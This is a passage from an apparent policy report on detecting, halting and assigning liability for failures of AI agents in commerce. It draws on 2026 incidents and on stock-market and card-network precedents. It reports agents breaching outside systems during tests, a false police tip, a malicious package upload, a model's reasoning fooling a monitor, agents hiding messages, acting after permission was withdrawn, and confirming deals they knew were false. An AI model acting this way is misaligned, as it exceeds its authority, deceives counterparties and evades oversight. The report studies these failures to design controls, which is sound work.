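On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The companies made the connection within a day of comparing Hugging Face's evidence of the harm with OpenAI's evidence of its source, but nine days had passed since the intrusion began.

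Better logs alone might not have prevented it. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about the same kind of test on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It took the system offline but resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

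### Who noticed, and how long it took

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler considers "Who knew, and when?" the question most likely to matter after an incident. Several disclosures from 2026 provide at least partial answers:

| Incident | When it happened | Who identified it first | When the other party learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI made the link on 20 July |
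| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic began notifying them on 27 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 7 October |
| An Anthropic test model submitted 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic | 8 October |

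Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had detected the activity. Anthropic had transcripts of what its models wrote and did, but it did not notice the earliest incident for about three months. Anthropic says that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January incident. Anthropic said in September that the search had left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff found the incident while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and an initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

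The false tip reached a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the department's system marked it as spam, so homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

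The spam filter prevented harm without anyone identifying the sender. No one had to identify the uploader either when an automatic check at PyPI, the public registry for Python software, removed a malicious package that a Claude model had uploaded. The package had been available for about an hour, and 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. A recipient or platform can limit the damage before it knows who is responsible, but the organisation running the agent may not find out and may let the agent try again elsewhere.

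Monitoring can also fail because it relies on the agent's own explanation. Anthropic tested a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found it would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they attributed the incidents largely to Claude's belief that it was in a simulation, but in September they said they had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements. An investigator reading a procurement agent's log should likewise give more weight to the agent's orders than to its stated reasons for them.

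Monitors can detect danger earlier when they are designed to look for specific behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

None of these incidents involved a deal between two companies' agents, and the cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards in released products. The detection times may therefore be a poor guide to commercial agents. They also come only from incidents that somebody found, so an average would leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet.

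### Warnings between organisations

OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic discover its own failures. OpenAI (2026) announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and the next day identified three incidents, involving activity it had overlooked since April.

The US government has since made some reporting compulsory. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House's AI task force now requires AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force did not specify penalties. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted this requirement, the task force's first "action". In November the task force also discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according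 to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The law that underlies US cyber information sharing was due to expire the following month.

A report to the government may not reach the companies at risk. To warn the vendor and the marketplace in the server purchase, the buyer would need to disclose the agent's version and the fault, but not the price or the supplier's name.

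Even a careful warning may have to leave out useful details. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. For the same reason, Anthropic gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. Other organisations can learn what kind of failure to look for, but may find it harder to tell whether their own systems are vulnerable.

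### Monitoring a population of agents

Some failures show up only when someone compares many deals. A marketplace could track prices, order times, message counts and the connections between agents. If many buyers placed orders within seconds of each other, their agents might be reacting to the same signal. If the same unusual sentence appeared in messages from 40 unrelated companies, a malicious instruction might be spreading. If orders kept going to whichever supplier replied first, the agents might have a bias that each buyer would mistake for a normal choice.

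Reading agents' messages may become a less reliable way to spot danger. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may hide messages inside ordinary text or develop ways of communicating that people cannot follow. A monitor could still detect unusual timing or price changes, though it might not be able to explain them.

Regulators can collect price data and still lack the information they need to spot a problem quickly. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes to the country's competition authority as they happen. But they did not report when they adopted pricing software, so Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used it. With the adoption dates, a price monitor would have detected the rise in margins sooner.

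False alarms are a major cost because most deals are harmless. The share of alarms that identify a real failure is:

share of real alarms = failures caught ÷ (failures caught + false alarms)

Suppose a marketplace handles a million deals a month, of which 100 are unsafe. A monitor that catches 95% of the unsafe deals and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones would produce 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take staff about 840 hours a month, and holding every flagged deal would delay thousands of legitimate purchases. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01% of safe deals, about half the alarms would be real, but using a stricter threshold to achieve this might miss more unsafe deals. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring could overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

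Monitoring also exposes information about companies that have done nothing wrong. The timing and size of a buyer's enquiries could reveal a planned expansion, even to someone who can't read the messages. An operator can reduce this risk by deleting records quickly, but this also destroys evidence of slow failures. Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”* notes that three months without detection is longer than many companies keep their logs. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Fable 5 customers' data would also have been too short to preserve evidence of such a failure.

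### What this means for the four proposals

The case for a duty on deploying organisations is strongest when an agent exceeds its authority. In the server purchase, only the buyer had both versions of the limit. The 2026 incidents also partly support this duty, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents and held the fullest records of what the agents did. But both companies, among the best equipped in AI, still missed or misjudged warning signs in their own systems. An ordinary buyer could not afford to search millions of transcripts, so it would probably need automatic checks.

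A platform can more easily see a danger that appears across several companies or in something it handles directly, as PyPI's removal of the package showed. A platform would not have noticed the buyer's outdated limit without access to the buyer's system. Any duty on platforms should therefore specify which signals the operator must monitor, or the operator could be liable for failures it could not detect.

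Anthropic's search suggests that vendors can find patterns on a scale that customers cannot. But Anthropic searched records of its own tests and internal work, which it could read freely. Monitoring customers' negotiations would involve confidential data, and the vendor might have no access to agents that run on another company's computers. The evidence is stronger for requiring vendors to investigate reported faults across their products than for expecting them to detect every bad deal.

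Common rules would have made it easier to connect OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. They could require shared transaction numbers, a minimum period for keeping logs and a deadline for notifying affected companies. These requirements would not have corrected the judgement of the OpenAI staff who let the test continue on 27 June, so the rules would also need to state which alerts require someone to pause an agent.

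The disclosures do not show how long companies take to notice failures in deals between their agents, how many they miss, or how often monitoring would interrupt legitimate trade. A marketplace could measure the first two by planting known faults in simulated deals and recording whether and when each party noticed. It could estimate false alarms by running a monitor on ordinary deals without letting it block them. Investigators could test whether combining companies' logs helps them trace failures to the right principal by examining the same failures with one company's records and then with all three companies' records, and comparing how long they took and how often they were right.

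## Whether the harm can be stopped or undone in time

The company that notices a failure may be too slow to stop it, or may lack the power to reverse it. In the server purchase, only the buyer could see that its agent was using an outdated limit, but once the deal was made, the buyer needed the supplier's agreement to cancel. The marketplace could have held the order at once, but it had no record of the limit, so it had no reason to act.

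Supporters of the four proposals disagree about which power matters most. A deploying organisation can stop its own agent without asking anyone. A marketplace can stop both sides of a deal, and a vendor may be able to stop every copy of a faulty agent. None of them can recall servers the supplier has already shipped, so supporters of common rules want companies to agree on cancellation rights before they trade.

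### What happens during the delay

The number of deals that go through before a halt depends on how fast the agent trades and how long the halt takes:

deals made before a halt = deals per minute × minutes of delay

If a faulty agent makes five deals a minute and a person takes 20 minutes to respond, the agent completes 100 deals, worth $1.6 million at $16,000 each. An automatic check that responded within six seconds would let through at most one deal.

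The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) notes that stock-trading programs could already send more than 1,000 orders a second. If a faulty program sent orders at that rate, averaging 300 shares at $20 each, a two-minute delay in stopping it would let through 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The delay includes the time it takes someone to notice the fault, decide to act and get the decision to the software. At the server buyer, only the last step failed, so faster staff would have made no difference.

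### Why a withdrawn permission may not take effect

An agent that reads its permission at the start may keep relying on it after someone withdraws it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, measured how often this happens. Agents worked through 18 tasks, under instructions that allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the experiment withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking whether their authority was still valid. The table gives the runs in which the agent finished the task without authority:

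| Model | No signal | Notice | Checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's systems refused some of its requests. The checking tool mainly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet. A buyer that corrects a spending limit should therefore update the record and also notify its agent. However, in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the notice came too late because the model had already sent the final request together with its preparations.

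Stopping the agent may not stop its work either. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a task can leave behind queued messages, reservations and credentials it has passed to other programs. Suppose the buyer's agent has placed an order in the marketplace's queue. An A2A cancellation is only a request, and even if the buyer receives confirmation of it, shuts the agent down and revokes its login, the marketplace might still process the order.

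In Zhu and Wang's tests, neither cancelling a task nor withdrawing the authority behind it stopped an action that the task had already scheduled. The action failed only when the service meant to carry it out also had a barrier against anything done under the old authority. In the server purchase, that service belongs to the marketplace or the supplier, so the buyer cannot install the barrier alone.

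Revoking everything at once would also stop valid work. For example, the procurement agent might also buy for a second department under a separate approval. Zhu and Wang would let those purchases continue only after the system had recorded that they now relied entirely on the second department's authority. If the system could not prove that the old authority had lost all effect, it would report the result as indeterminate, so that nobody mistook a lack of response for a successful shutdown.

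Revocation cannot undo every effect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that withdrawing access cannot recall information that someone has already received. If the buyer's agent revealed its company's expansion plans during the negotiation, the supplier would still know them after the companies cancelled the order.

### Checking authority at the moment of commitment

The most direct remedy for the server purchase is to check the limit in the same step that makes the order binding. Santos-Grueiro tested a version in which the service verifies the agent's authority and applies the change as one operation, so the authority cannot change in between. It allowed no unauthorised actions, regardless of the model's behaviour. It added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds, a negligible delay in a negotiation lasting several days.

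The $16,000 order would fail this check, and the agent could look for a cheaper configuration. Agents can recover from a refusal if they have an alternative. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet were not told that they had lost permission to publish to a live system. In 11 of 12 runs, they then followed a suggestion in their instructions and published to a test system, for which they had separate approval.

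The check is harder when one company holds the limit and another records the order, because two separate systems cannot easily act in a single step. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, in which the buyer's system would authorise one exact order for a short time and the marketplace would use up that authorisation when it accepted the order. If the buyer lowered its limit in the meantime, the reservation would remain valid until it expired, so with a 30-second reservation the order could still go through for up to about 30 seconds. A shorter reservation would reduce that time, but more valid orders would fail when the connection was slow.

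The check also has to cover related purchases. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a buyer who wants one item and delegates to two agents, each with permission to buy one. Each purchase passes its own check, and the buyer ends up with two items. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in one step. The server buyer would need to handle its $10,000 budget the same way if several agents shared it.

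Asking a person to confirm each commitment takes more effort than an automatic check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests tire people, who may respond by granting broad, lasting approval. Asking less often, however, leaves old permissions in force.

### Asking both agents to confirm the terms

Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before they commit. In the server purchase, the buyer's acknowledgement would include the $16,000 price while the buyer could still refuse it. A manager could read the acknowledgement, or a program could compare the price with the current limit. Without either check, the agents would only confirm the price they had already agreed on.

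Agents can also confirm unsound deals. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which five models each controlled 20 agents for a week. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers, and did so more often when they faced deadlines. Both sides confirmed 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. When the agents were instructed to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%.

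The marketplace could prevent a seller from selling the same item to two buyers by reserving the item as soon as the seller accepted an offer. More confirmation between the seller and each buyer would not prevent this, because neither buyer can see the other's deal.

### Waiting before a deal becomes final

Once two agents have agreed, their companies may have a contract that neither can end alone. If a company refused delivery of servers its agent had ordered, the supplier could claim damages. Card networks can require refunds only because banks and merchants have accepted their rules in advance.

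A waiting period, such as a one-day hold by the marketplace, lets the buyer withdraw from a deal before it becomes final, without the supplier's consent. The period has to be longer than the buyer's response time. If staff took 20 minutes to respond to the agent making five deals a minute, a half-hour hold would let them cancel all 100 deals, but they would have ten minutes to cancel the first.

The supplier bears much of the cost of holding an order while the buyer can still cancel. It has to set aside servers that another customer might want, and it may lose money if prices change. If cancelling were free, a buyer could also order from four suppliers and cancel three of the orders. A cancellation fee would discourage this, but a high fee would make genuine mistakes expensive to correct. A company replacing a failed server might be unable to wait for the hold to end. The marketplace could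 limit the hold to large orders or new trading partners, but it would then miss small errors that an agent repeated many times.

### How stock markets divide the work

Brokers, exchanges and a regulator share the job of stopping bad stock trades. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", even when a customer's software generates the orders. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identity without these checks. The SEC cites an estimate that this trading made up 38% of average daily volume in the US stock market.

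In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, criticises firms that let a trading venue set their financial limits. FINRA also recommends reviewing the controls that return a temporarily raised credit limit to normal. Under the same approach, the marketplace in the server purchase could enforce the spending limit, but the buyer would be responsible for setting it and keeping it current.

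An exchange can pause trading for everyone, and the regulator approves the thresholds. In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute halt across all US markets for any stock whose price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). A later system, Limit Up-Limit Down, blocks trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. The width of the band depends on the stock's price and starts at 5% above and below the average, according to the trade association SIFMA (2020).

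### The Flash Crash

The SEC approved the five-minute halts in response to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell almost 1,000 points in 15 minutes. That afternoon a fund manager was using a program to sell E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders first bought the contracts, then began selling them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

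FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade, according to the IFM (2011), a futures-industry institute. Prices then stabilised and began to recover, although the program kept selling until 2:51.

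Prices began to recover while the original seller was still active, which suggests that the pause helped. But one episode cannot show what would have happened without it, and the recovery was incomplete. The FIA, a futures trade association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but far fewer orders than before were waiting near the market price. Some traders doubted that wider use of pauses would solve the problem. In Euromoney's *Markets*, Joe Saluzzi of the trading firm Themis predicted that such a crash would happen again.

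### Knight Capital

In 2012, staff at the broker Knight Capital watched a trading failure unfold with no automatic limit to stop it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, a setting that the new software had reused activated an old program on the eighth server. The old program no longer counted the orders it had filled, so it kept sending more. From 212 customer orders, it produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

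Knight had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old program there too. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

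Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight. The SEC (2013) announced that the company would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. The rule made the party best able to block the orders responsible for doing so, but Knight had not built an adequate control. A similar duty on companies that deploy agents would need to include regular tests of whether a limit stops an order.

### Pauses in a market of AI traders

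Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested trading pauses in a simulated stock market. They recorded how three language models reacted to fake news, then simulated hundreds of traders that reacted the same way. In every run with 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market because the agents all sold their entire holdings within one decision cycle. The Limit Up-Limit Down pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs.

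Two controls outside the model did prevent the crash. One automatically froze orders without waiting for the model's answer, and the other set fixed limits on losses. In a scenario without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of 2010's from 9.2% to 17.3%, and the same controls removed the extra fall. None of the 15 published designs for AI trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed described a halt that worked without waiting for the model. Their market was simulated, but their results, like Knight's experience, support automatic limits close to the agent, with an exchange's pause as a backup.

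### Where the comparison with stock markets fails

An exchange can compare each trade with recent prices because a company's ordinary shares are interchangeable. Server orders are harder to compare because they differ in configuration, delivery and support. A marketplace might notice that a standard machine had doubled in price, but the $16,000 order could be normal for the market and still too large for this buyer.

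Agents also lack a common venue. The SEC's rules can halt a stock on every US exchange, whereas agents shut out of one marketplace can keep dealing on another or by email. Even exchanges under one regulator had trouble coordinating in 2010. Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes SEC chairman Mary Schapiro as saying that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had made the disruption worse. The rules of agent marketplaces in different countries would probably differ more.

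Regulators investigating the Flash Crash had each exchange's prices for every millisecond. Two companies without a common clock may disagree about whether a deal came before a halt, or whether a limit changed before a sale.

Trades are also easier to reverse in stock markets. In January 2010, exchanges cancelled trades in the chip company Rambus after erroneous orders had pushed its share price down by about 35%. The exchanges already had a rule for "clearly erroneous" trades, and no goods had to be returned. A marketplace could adopt a similar rule for servers, but it would work best before delivery.

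The broker's duty is the easiest part of the system to copy because a spending limit needs no shared price, venue or clock. Pauses suit failures that involve many agents at once. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that begin with higher fees or slower access for particular agents and can extend to all non-essential activity. A sudden rise in transactions between agents could trigger them. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the triggers of circuit breakers that protect shared resources, so that agents cannot stay just below them. Stock markets, by contrast, publish their thresholds, which lets traders plan for a pause and check whether it was justified.

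### Who answers for a wrongful halt

Stopping a deal can be wrongful because the deal was sound or because the company that stopped it had no right to. If the buyer's own system refuses a valid order before acceptance, the buyer loses the purchase and usually has no one else to hold responsible. If the buyer withdraws after acceptance, it may owe the supplier damages. If the marketplace holds a valid order, its terms determine whether it compensates either company. If a vendor stops an agent by mistake, its terms usually leave most of the loss with its customer. The supplier has no contract with that vendor, so it might find it hard to recover a lost sale.

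Liability for wrongful halts can lead a company to let bad deals through. Suppose the marketplace estimates a 10% chance that the server order is a mistake, which would cost the buyer $6,000. If the order is sound, holding it for a day will cost the supplier $200. The hold avoids an expected loss of $600 at an expected cost of $180, so it is worthwhile overall. But if the marketplace must compensate the supplier for a mistaken hold and owes the buyer nothing for a missed one, its cheapest choice is to let the order through.

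Blame is easier to assign for a wrongful halt than for a failure to halt, which further discourages intervention. The supplier can identify who wrongly stopped an order and what the delay cost, but when no one stops a harmful order, the buyer, supplier and marketplace can each argue that another should have acted. An employee has a similar reason to hesitate, because disconnecting a working system causes a visible loss they may have to answer for.

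American courts generally protect stock exchanges from private damages claims when the exchanges act as regulators, for example by halting trading. This protection does not cover their ordinary commercial business, and a private server marketplace could not count on it. The marketplace's contracts could instead offer similar protection for short pauses made in good faith on stated grounds. Complete immunity would be dangerous, because a marketplace that sold its own servers could freeze competitors' orders and claim to be acting out of caution. The protection could therefore end after a day unless the marketplace gave reasons, and it could exclude cancellations, because a supplier loses the whole sale when an order is cancelled.

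The marketplace could also charge a fee on every deal to compensate suppliers for mistaken holds. In the earlier monitoring example, a million deals a month produced about 10,000 false alarms. Paying $200 for each mistaken hold would cost $2 million a month, or $2 a deal. Suppliers would no longer bear the cost of these holds alone, and the marketplace would have less reason to ignore a warning. It would also have less reason to reduce false alarms, unless it paid part of the compensation from its own profits.

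## Whether making someone pay leads them to intervene

A company that could prevent a bad deal may not do so if someone else bears the loss. Card payments offer some of the best evidence on whether liability changes this, because card networks and regulators have repeatedly moved fraud losses from one party to another, and the industry has measured fraud before and after these changes. That evidence concerns purchases by people. The card networks' rules for agents are only months old and don't assign liability for the most important losses.

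### How a card payment works and how a chargeback reverses it

Suppose a shopper buys a vacuum cleaner online for $480. The shopper's bank is the issuer, the merchant's bank is the acquirer, and a network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two.

1. The merchant sends the card details to its acquirer, which passes a request through the network to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks the account and looks for signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment within seconds.
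3. The merchant submits the final amount, and the network calculates what each bank owes.
4. The issuer pays the acquirer, the acquirer pays the merchant, and each deducts a fee. The shopper later pays the issuer.

A chargeback sends the money back along the same route:

1. The shopper disputes the payment with the issuer.
2. The issuer chooses a category from the network's rules, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and files the dispute. It often credits the shopper while it investigates.
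3. The acquirer takes the money back from the merchant, which can accept the loss or send evidence that the sale was sound.
4. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides, and the losing side pays a fee.

When a merchant goes bankrupt, its acquirer has to cover the chargebacks, so the acquirer has a reason to watch merchants' conduct even though it takes no part in their sales. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing from the American law firm Goodwin, warns that merchants with high chargeback rates risk penalties or the loss of their acquirer. In this case, at least, liability leads a company to intervene in deals it would otherwise have little interest in.

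When an AI agent makes a purchase, the company that offers the agent, which Visa calls an "Agentic Payment Provider", is outside this route. *Four stories about the same purchase*, from the newsletter of the agent software company TinyFish, explains that under Visa's rulebook the provider supplies the context of the instruction and a payment token that stands in for the card number. The provider plays no part in authorization, clearing or settlement. A chargeback can therefore take money from the merchant but not from the provider, even if the provider's software made the mistake.

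### Three ways of placing fraud losses

**The less secure side pays.** Until 2015, the card issuer usually bore the loss when a criminal copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the fake in an American shop. Chips prevent this by producing a new code for each payment, but only if the shop's terminal reads them. Issuers had to pay for the chip cards and merchants for the terminals, so each could wait for the other.

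On 1 October 2015 the card networks moved the loss to the merchant's side if the issuer had supplied a chip card and the shop still swiped the stripe. The issuer still paid if the shop had a chip terminal but the card had no chip, if both sides had upgraded, or if neither had.

Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip terminals was 76% lower in December 2017 than two years earlier. But criminals also moved to remote payments. According to the Federal Reserve, fraud on in-person card payments fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total increased by about $400 million. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip did not cause all of the rise in remote fraud, but the new rule gave nobody a reason to secure remote payments.

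In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal persuades someone to send a bank transfer. British banks could once refuse a refund because the customer had authorised the payment. Since 7 October 2024, the payments regulator has required the sending firm to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000, and the receiving firm to contribute half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. Splitting the refund gave receiving firms a direct reason to look for criminals among their own account holders.

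The effect on fraud is less clear than with chips. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, recorded £450.7 million of losses in 2024, 2% less than in 2023, and 20% fewer cases. But the rule applied for only the last 12 weeks of that year. In the first half of 2025, cases fell again while losses rose 12%. More victims were getting their money back, but the figures do not show that banks were stopping more of the money from reaching fraudsters.

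American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the card networks' "zero liability" promises usually remove even that, so banks and merchants have to absorb the losses or prevent the fraud. The security researcher Ross Anderson compared how countries handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines in the 1980s and early 1990s. American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer. He found that banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had less fraud and spent less on security, but used the money more effectively. The comparison supports the idea that making banks liable leads them to prevent fraud, but it can't show how large the effect is, because the countries differed in other ways too.

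The chip rule had the clearest result, perhaps because merchants knew which terminal to buy and which losses they would avoid by buying it. But British banks that want to reduce scams have to choose among warnings, delays and account checks, none of which reliably identifies a customer who has been deceived.

### The party that can prevent the loss most cheaply

Economists and lawyers use the term "least-cost avoider" for the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. In the 1960s, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the principle that this party should bear the loss, because it will then pay for prevention whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

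Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of overspending by $180 on each purchase. The expected loss is 0.02 × $180 = $3.60. A check that reliably prevents the error costs $2 per purchase, so it saves $1.60 overall. A company will buy the check if:

its share of the loss × chance of the loss × size of the loss > cost of the check

In this example, spending $2 on the check saves $3.60 for a company that bears the whole loss, so it buys the check. If it bore only half the loss, it would save $1.80 and wouldn't buy the check. A company has to bear more than 56% of the loss before the check is worth buying on its own.

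An equal split can still work if the two companies share the cost of the check. Each would pay $1 to save $1.80. But they would have to agree on this beforehand, and each would prefer that the other pay the full $2. The split also works if each company has a cheap check of its own. In Britain, for example, the sending bank can question an unusual transfer and the receiving bank can freeze a suspicious account. Avoiding half the loss may justify either step.

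The chip rule also avoids the problem, by making the loss depend on who took the precaution. A merchant that buys a terminal escapes the whole loss it would otherwise have borne. A similar rule for agents could make the provider liable for the $180 if it failed to send the shopper's limit with the payment, and the bank liable if it received the limit and ignored it. Each would then save the full $3.60 by doing its own part.

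A check that catches only half the errors saves $1.80 on average. If it costs $2, it loses money even for a company that bears the whole loss, so liability should not lead anyone to buy it.

When an agent overspends, the provider is usually the least-cost avoider, because it has both the shopper's instruction and the final price and can easily compare them. The merchant knows the price but not the limit. The issuer sees the payment, but according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), it may not see what the shopper authorised. At the banking conference described in that article, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

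The least-cost avoider is harder to identify when an agent stays within its instructions but chooses badly. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It books flights for the wrong weekend and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The shopper's instruction might have been vague, the provider's model might have misread it, or the airline's agent might have taken advantage. Wagman suggests settling in advance which party could prevent such harm most cheaply, with the chip shift as a model. But no party here could escape liability by buying one piece of equipment, so a rule for bad judgement would have to define what a competent agent would have done.

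### What the card networks require for agents

Card rules distinguish payments that the cardholder takes part in at the moment of purchase from payments that the merchant starts later under an earlier approval, such as subscription charges. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by FBT Gibbons, another American law firm, explains why an agent's purchase fits neither description. The shopper may have given the instruction weeks before and may never have dealt with the merchant that the agent chose.

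Visa addressed agents directly in a framework that Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date to 18 April 2026. The requirements stand in section 4.1.23 of the rulebook's edition of 24 October 2026. They divide the work roughly as follows:

| Party | What Visa's rules provide |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Registers with Visa, verifies the user's instruction, enforces limits that match it and keeps records |
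| Cardholder | Accepts responsibility for the agent's actions |
| Visa | Can disqualify a provider |

Goodwin describes the provider's duties as a "defensible chain of authorization". TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* adds that order confirmations must remain available for 120 days, and quotes the clause that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

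Visa's rules thus require the provider to prevent overspending but make the cardholder bear the first loss. By the reasoning above, the provider should bear it, because the provider can check the limit more easily. The threat of disqualification partly corrects this, since a provider that lost access to Visa cards would lose far more than $180 and so has a strong reason to avoid repeated failures. But Visa is unlikely to remove a provider with millions of users over one vacuum cleaner, and removal would not repay the shopper. Goodwin also notes that a provider that complies will probably avoid the network's fines, but can still face a customer's claim that it exceeded its authority.

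Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that serves merchants in disputes, says Visa has confirmed that zero liability covers purchases by AI agents. This promise and the responsibility clause can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Zero liability protects cardholders from unauthorised charges, and the clause makes an agent's purchase look authorised. If the agent broke a limit, the outcome of a dispute would depend on whether the purchase counts as the cardholder's own.

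FBT Gibbons found no equivalent clause in Mastercard's public processing rules, which don't mention agents. Mastercard instead governs agents through products such as Agent Pay and "agentic tokens", so disputes have to be settled under older rules on stored cards, authentication and chargebacks. Suresh writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that, in practice, Mastercard's Acceptance Framework lets merchants take agents' payments under their existing card agreements. Suresh runs agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, which speaks for merchants and would like them to bear less of the loss.

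American Express has gone furthest in accepting losses. In April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, a commitment to protect card members' purchases through registered agents, including when the agent makes an error. American Express often acts as network, issuer and acquirer at once, so it can make this promise without first negotiating with thousands of banks. It also has a commercial reason to do so, since half of the consumers in a Worldpay survey that Suresh cites said that fraud protection would increase their trust. In the same survey, 45% were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, and 95% had at least one concern. However, the promise does not determine whether the merchant has to bear part of the loss.

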